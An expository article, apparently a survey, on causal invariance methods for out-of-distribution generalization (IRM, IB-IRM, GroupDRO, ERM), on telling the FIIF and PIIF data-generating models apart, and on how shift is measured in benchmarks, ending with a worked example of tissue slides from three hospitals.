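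On the eight tasks with enough training domains for methods such as IRM and IB-IRM, none of these methods improved on an ordinary model that used the arguably causal columns. Because the classification of columns was uncertain, Nastl and Hardt also tried removing or adding single columns and tested 500 random subsets per task. No subset did significantly better than the full set, except for a few in one task, which was to predict whether students answer questions correctly.

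One explanation, from Nastl and Hardt, is that domains may only reweight the same examples. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the label Y. In the PIIF coin example, the training and test data contain the same combinations of C, S and Y, but reweighting them reverses the relation between S and Y.

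*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replies that the study did not test causal theory under the conditions the theory requires. It examines three of the tasks where causal models had done worst relative to full models. The relation to the label changed most for many columns classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and barely changed for many classified as non-causal. The classification may have been wrong, or unmeasured causes may have differed between domains.

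They add a simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is meant to be a causal feature and r a set of non-causal ones. Training uses s = 1. If s is still 1 at test time, the model with all features does better, but if s is −1, the model with only x does better. When x and r are independent with mean zero, the errors of the two models are equal at s = ½, so the relation between r and y must lose more than half its strength before dropping r helps. The simulation is about stability more than causality, because an SCM with this equation would make r a cause of y as well.

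*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks. The training environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even the right ones can predict weakly in a particular test environment. In its example, doctors predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A model limited to causes such as sun exposure is safe, but one that also uses a symptom unaffected by skin tone is more accurate.

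A few labelled examples from the new population can help choose between such models. For linear regression, the paper proves that this works if the models' risks on that population differ by more than roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate models and n the number of labelled examples. If the differences are smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the causal knowledge. The result assumes enough training data and a limited shift in the inputs, and it applies to one known target population rather than the worst case.

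### Label noise as an explanation

Qiao and Low ask when IRM and GroupDRO should beat ERM, and answer that label noise matters. Suppose that a linear model has enough parameters to memorize all n training examples. Let γ be the share of examples whose spurious feature matches the correct label, and η the share of labels that are then flipped at random. A classifier based on the invariant features must memorize the ηn flipped labels. One based on the spurious feature must memorize about

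n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

more examples than that. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.95, the spurious classifier has to memorize 50 extra examples without noise but only 25 with 25% noise. Gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. If the spurious feature needs smaller weights than the invariant ones, noise can therefore make it the cheaper choice.

IRMv1 makes wrong labels difficult to memorize because its penalty reverses the gradient when the model becomes too confident about an example. GroupDRO only slows memorization. On Colored MNIST, these methods increasingly outperformed ERM as Qiao and Low added noise.

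The advantage did not carry over to real images. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds into two environments, one with twice as many examples from the rare groups as the other. Without added noise, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% for ERM, 82.6% for GroupDRO and 78.5% for IRM. With 10% noise, the accuracies were 64.6%, 65.6% and 63.3%, respectively. On PACS with 25% noise, ERM scored 74.5%, GroupDRO 74.7% and IRM 71.0%. These results benefited from a validation set from the test distribution.

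Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less. In real images, the spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the invariant one, as with gender and hair colour in portraits. The strength of the spurious correlation also differed by less than 2 percentage points between their two Waterbirds environments, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST, so IRM had little variation to learn from. They also acknowledge that some of their GroupDRO scores were well below published ones, so their search for settings was incomplete.

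### Why scores do not settle theorems

A low score could refute an OOD guarantee only if the theorem's conditions held and training had found an exact solution. Nastl and Hardt therefore state that their findings do not contradict causal theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in the data they studied.

Even if all the conditions held, a method with a guarantee could lose to ERM on a benchmark. In the PIIF coin example, the predictor that repeats S beats the best worst-case predictor 90% to 75% if the test environment resembles training. A benchmark with only mild shifts would rank the predictor without a guarantee first, even though that predictor could fail badly in other environments.

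High scores are similarly limited as evidence because different assumptions can lead to the same result. A method may do well because it selects a subgraph, has a better pretrained network or received more careful tuning. Benchmarks also test only a few of the environments that a theorem covers, so success on them cannot establish worst-case performance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about ERM. Its usual assumption that training and test data follow one distribution is no more testable in advance than an assumption of invariance.

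## Finding out which causal model fits a dataset

The "SCM support" entries help people choose a method only if they can tell whether their data follow FIIF or PIIF. Researchers usually decide this by considering how the labels arose, because they can rarely tell from the data alone.

### Judging from how the labels arose

Ahuja and colleagues place Terra Incognita (the wildlife pictures in DomainBed) and COCO (images of everyday objects) under FIIF. They explain in a footnote that this assumes the people who labelled the images did not need the background. They acknowledge that we do not know which model holds for real data, and recommend IB-IRM in that case because their theory supports it under both models.

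Which causal model fits depends on how the pictures were labelled. If annotators guess the species in blurred pictures from the background, the data are closer to PIIF. The relation between the animal's shape and the label may then also differ between cameras, so shape would not be invariant either.

For medical images, the causal model that fits can depend on how the labels were made. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays of collapsed lungs in which many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the diagnosis behind the label also drew on other examinations, the lung's appearance may leave some doubt about the label. The tube then adds information, as under PIIF. If a radiologist labelled each image from the lung alone, the tube adds nothing and the data follow FIIF.

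The same population can produce either model, depending on how examples are selected for the dataset. Let C be a fair coin, let the label Y differ from C 25% of the time, and let S be an unrelated fair coin. Suppose an archivist keeps every example in which S matches Y, and one ninth of the others. In the archive, S matches Y 90% of the time, and the data are identical to the training data in the PIIF coin example. If the archivist selects by whether S matches C instead, the result is the FIIF version.

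### What environment labels can reveal

With environment labels, you can test whether a feature's relation to the label changes between environments. The table shows the results of this test for the coin example with two training hospitals, where S has an error rate of 10% at one and 20% at the other.

| Test | FIIF | PIIF |
|---|---|---|
| How often S matches the label in each hospital | 70% and 65% | 90% and 80% |
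| How often C matches the label in each hospital | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |
| Does S add information once C is known? | No | Yes |

The relation between S and the label changes under both models, so finding an unstable feature does not show which model holds. The last test does, but it requires C, which nobody observes directly in an image. A learned feature set that passes the invariance test is an unreliable substitute for two reasons:

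- It may contain only part of C. The rest of the input then adds information about the label even under FIIF.
- It may contain spurious features that happened not to vary. If S had an error rate of 10% in both hospitals, C and S together would pass the test, and the data would look like FIIF with S as an invariant feature. A third hospital with a different error rate would show that they follow PIIF.

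If the variables are observed, as in a table of medical measurements, a causal discovery method may be able to determine whether a column is a cause or an effect of the label. Montagna and Locatello's theorem covers this case, but it also assumes no selection bias, so it does not apply to an archive like the one above.

People who control the labelling could run a more direct test by hiding the background in a sample of images and asking annotators to label them again. If the labels changed no more than they usually do between annotators, the background probably had little influence on them. This test would not work for outcomes such as a laboratory measurement or a later relapse.

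### Measuring the kind of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure two kinds of difference between a training environment and a test environment. Let p and q be their distributions, and let z stand for the features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the environments:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but predict the label differently:

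D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Train a network to tell which environment an example came from, given its input and label.
2. Estimate how common each value of the network's features is in each environment, and separate the values that are almost absent from one of them.
3. Approximate the two integrals by sampling.

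Most datasets showed mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in Terra Incognita and in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST and in a modified version of CelebA. No algorithm consistently beat ERM on both groups of datasets.

Diversity shift is relevant to the support columns in Ahuja and colleagues' table, because a spurious feature that takes new values at test time lacks support overlap. Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift does not identify the SCM. The causal graph in *OoD-Bench* assumes that a fixed rule determines the label from the invariant features. This is FIIF without noise, but Colored MNIST follows PIIF.

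The estimates also depend on which features the network keeps. Suppose the colour in Colored MNIST has an error rate of 10% in training and 90% at test time, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The formula gives a correlation shift of 0.80 for colour alone and 0.65 for colour and digit together. Ye and colleagues obtained 0.67, which suggests that their network kept both. Under FIIF with the same rates, colour alone would give 0.40, but both features together would give 0, because the label's probability given both is the same in training and at test time. A low estimate therefore does not show that the spurious feature is stable.

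*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, and correlation shift to a hidden variable associated with both the label and some features. The FIIF example does not fit this division. Its correlation between colour and label reverses, but the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same, so it is also a case of covariate shift.

Estimating either measure requires labelled examples from both environments. People without labelled test data can compare only their training environments with each other.

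### Counting labels and attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe data by recorded attributes such as colour, camera location or hospital. They varied three kinds of shift separately:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not at test time.
- Low-data drift: some attribute values are rare in training.
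- Unseen data shift: some attribute values are absent from training.

Wiles and colleagues also varied the amount of label noise and the size of the training set, and trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. They found that pretraining and data augmentation often helped, but found no easy way to select the best method in advance. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the framework to shifts that occur together.

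If attributes are recorded, counting how often each attribute value occurs with each label shows which combinations are rare or missing. But both SCMs can produce the same counts. For example, S matches the label in 70% of examples both under FIIF, if S differs from C in 10% of examples, and under PIIF, if S differs from the label in 30%.

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, use such counts to choose an algorithm without identifying the SCM. They trained a selector on many resampled datasets. Its inputs include how often the label and the attribute agree, how unbalanced each is, and the size of the training set. It predicts which of five algorithms will come within 5 percentage points of the lowest worst-group error. On new tasks, using the algorithm it selected gave a lower error than always using the same algorithm.

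The selector chooses only among ERM, GroupDRO and three simpler corrections for unbalanced groups, so it cannot help with the choice between IRM and IB-IRM. It also generally needs labels for the spurious attribute, and Jiang and Teney do not expect it to work on shifts unlike those in its training data.

### Deriving a constraint from the causal graph

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask how each recorded attribute came to be related to the label. The answer determines which independence constraint the causal features satisfy, and so which one a learned representation should satisfy. The examples in the table use a hypothetical model that diagnoses lung disease from X-rays.

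| Relation between attribute and label | Example | The causal features are independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Image brightness set by the scanner | Among all patients |
| Causal: the label influences the attribute | Chest tube inserted after diagnosis | Among patients with the same label |
| Confounded: both have a common cause | Pacemaker, because age affects both | Among all patients |
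| Selected: inclusion depends on both | Archive that favours certain combinations | Among patients with the same label |

The chest tube is related to the lung's appearance because the disease affects both, so the relation disappears among patients with the same diagnosis. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis also creates a relation between the pacemaker and the lung's appearance that is absent among patients overall. Among patients with the disease, those whose lungs look healthy are more likely to be old, and so to have a pacemaker.

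DANN's constraint, independence among all examples, is therefore right for the pacemaker, while independence within each label is right for the tube. Neither is right for both. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint linking the causal features, the attribute and the label is valid for all four relations. They also apply this result to IRM, but IRM's constraint concerns the environment, and the causal features satisfy it whenever their relation to the label stays constant.

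The entry "PIIF" isn't specific enough for choosing between these constraints. If the lung's appearance leaves some doubt about the disease, the tube and the pacemaker both add information about the label, so both examples are PIIF even though they require different constraints.

Data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Kaur and colleagues also give tests for distinguishing the other three relations:

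1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attribute, the relation comes from selection.
2. If not, but the input is independent of the environment given the attribute and the label, the label influences the attribute.
3. Otherwise, the two have a common cause.

These tests assume that all attributes are recorded, that every attribute correlated with the label has the same kind of relation to it, and that the mix of causal features is the same in every environment. If the mix differs, someone has to specify the relation from knowledge of how the data arose, and the constraint must also apply within each environment.

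An experiment on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, shows how much the choice can matter. The type of toy influences the lighting, and the environments contain different toys.

| Constraint on the features | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each environment | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting within each label | 79.7% |
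| Independent of lighting within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The last constraint is the correct one. The others still beat ERM, but accuracy fell below 40% when Kaur and colleagues gave an incorrect constraint too much weight. On Colored MNIST, where the environments contain the same kinds of digits, the last two constraints differed by only 0.7 points. The researchers tuned all methods with validation data that followed the test distribution, so users without such data may gain less. Even the correct constraint does not remove the influence of unrecorded spurious attributes.

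### Test environments without a harmful shift

Testing several models on a held-out hospital, instead of answering the causal question, helps only if the spurious features change enough there. In the PIIF coin example, the model that repeats S beats the one that repeats C unless S is wrong at least 25% of the time in the held-out hospital.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Under these conditions, better accuracy in the training environments no longer correlates with better accuracy at test time. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise.

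Users can apply the same check to their own held-out hospital by plotting each model's test accuracy against its training-environment accuracy. A falling line would be evidence of a harmful spurious feature but would not prove PIIF, because models that have not learned C well can also gain from S under FIIF. A rising line is weak evidence of safety, because Salaudeen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in subsets that sometimes contained more than half of a benchmark's test examples.

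### Checking constructed environments

When nobody recorded the environments, researchers sometimes construct them. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for industrial data in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*. They cluster examples by columns that describe the domain, such as a machine's operating conditions, and merge small clusters until each has enough examples. Training then penalizes differences in average loss between the clusters.

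Large clusters make the average losses easier to estimate but may not reveal any spurious feature. The paper's main comparison varies the synthetic data generator and the weighting of examples, so it does not show how much the constructed environments contribute. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that equal average losses do not imply the same relation to the label. For example, a model could have the same error rate in two clusters but miss 10 faults per 100 machines in one and raise 10 false alarms per 100 in the other.

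A test based on the separate classifiers in ZIN's objective could check whether constructed environments contain usable information. One would train a shared classifier and a separate classifier for each environment, then compare their losses on held-out examples. Random groups of the same sizes would serve as a control. If separate classifiers reduce the loss no more for the constructed environments than for the random groups, the environments contain no information that IRM can use.

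A large reduction in loss is not enough, because splitting balanced classes by label lowers the loss by a full bit but is useless for IRM. The probe also needs at least one feature already known to be invariant, for which separate classifiers should not lower the loss.

### A worked case: tissue slides from three hospitals

Suppose a team has microscope slides from three hospitals and wants to recognize tumour tissue in slides from a fourth. The team knows the following:

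- The task is classification, and the records show which hospital each slide came from.
- Pathologists labelled the slides by looking at them.
- Each hospital's stain has its own typical colour, and the fourth hospital's colour does not occur in training.

The team must assume the rest:

- The pathologists judged the tissue's structure and ignored the stain, which makes the data FIIF.
- They used the same criteria in every hospital.
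- Every tissue structure in the fourth hospital's slides also occurs in training, so the invariant features overlap.

These facts and assumptions lead to the row for FIIF classification with overlap in the invariant features but not in the spurious ones. In that row, IB-ERM and IB-IRM have a guarantee, but ERM and IRM do not. In the ten-row table, only the FIIF half of IB-IRM's entry gives a relevant guarantee. The entries for IRM and EIIL concern PIIF, and GIB and CIGA select parts of graphs.

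But the theorem behind this row does not cover the slides as they are, because the hospitals' typical colours differ. It requires the spurious features to be a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise that averages zero in every training hospital. If stain colour is unrelated to the tissue, subtracting each hospital's average colour would fix this. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers whose inputs are an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features, so no row provides a guarantee for a neural network trained on pixels.

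The graph-based approach of Kaur and colleagues leads to another option. If the stain is independent of the label, DANN's constraint is correct as long as all the hospitals have the same mix of tissue. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, stains must be compared within each hospital, which is impossible when each hospital uses only one.

Now suppose that the label is whether the cancer later returned, and that staff often used a newer scanner to rescan the slides of patients who relapsed. The tissue does not fully determine the outcome, and the scanner's effect on the image adds information about that outcome, so the data follow PIIF.

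| | Tumour marked by a pathologist | Relapse recorded later |
|---|---|---|
| SCM | FIIF, if the pathologist ignored the stain | PIIF |
| Invariant overlap | Assumed | Assumed |
| Spurious overlap | No, because the stain is new | Yes, if the fourth hospital uses the same scanners |
| Linear methods with a guarantee | IB-ERM, IB-IRM | IRM, IB-IRM |
| Further condition | Spurious noise averages zero in each hospital | Enough varied hospitals |

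Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, three hospitals are enough for IRM only if there are at most two spurious dimensions. If the scanners change the average red, green and blue values independently, there are at least three spurious dimensions, which exceeds that limit. The team could test its method by leaving out each training hospital in turn, but each model would then learn from only two hospitals, which is enough for only one spurious dimension.
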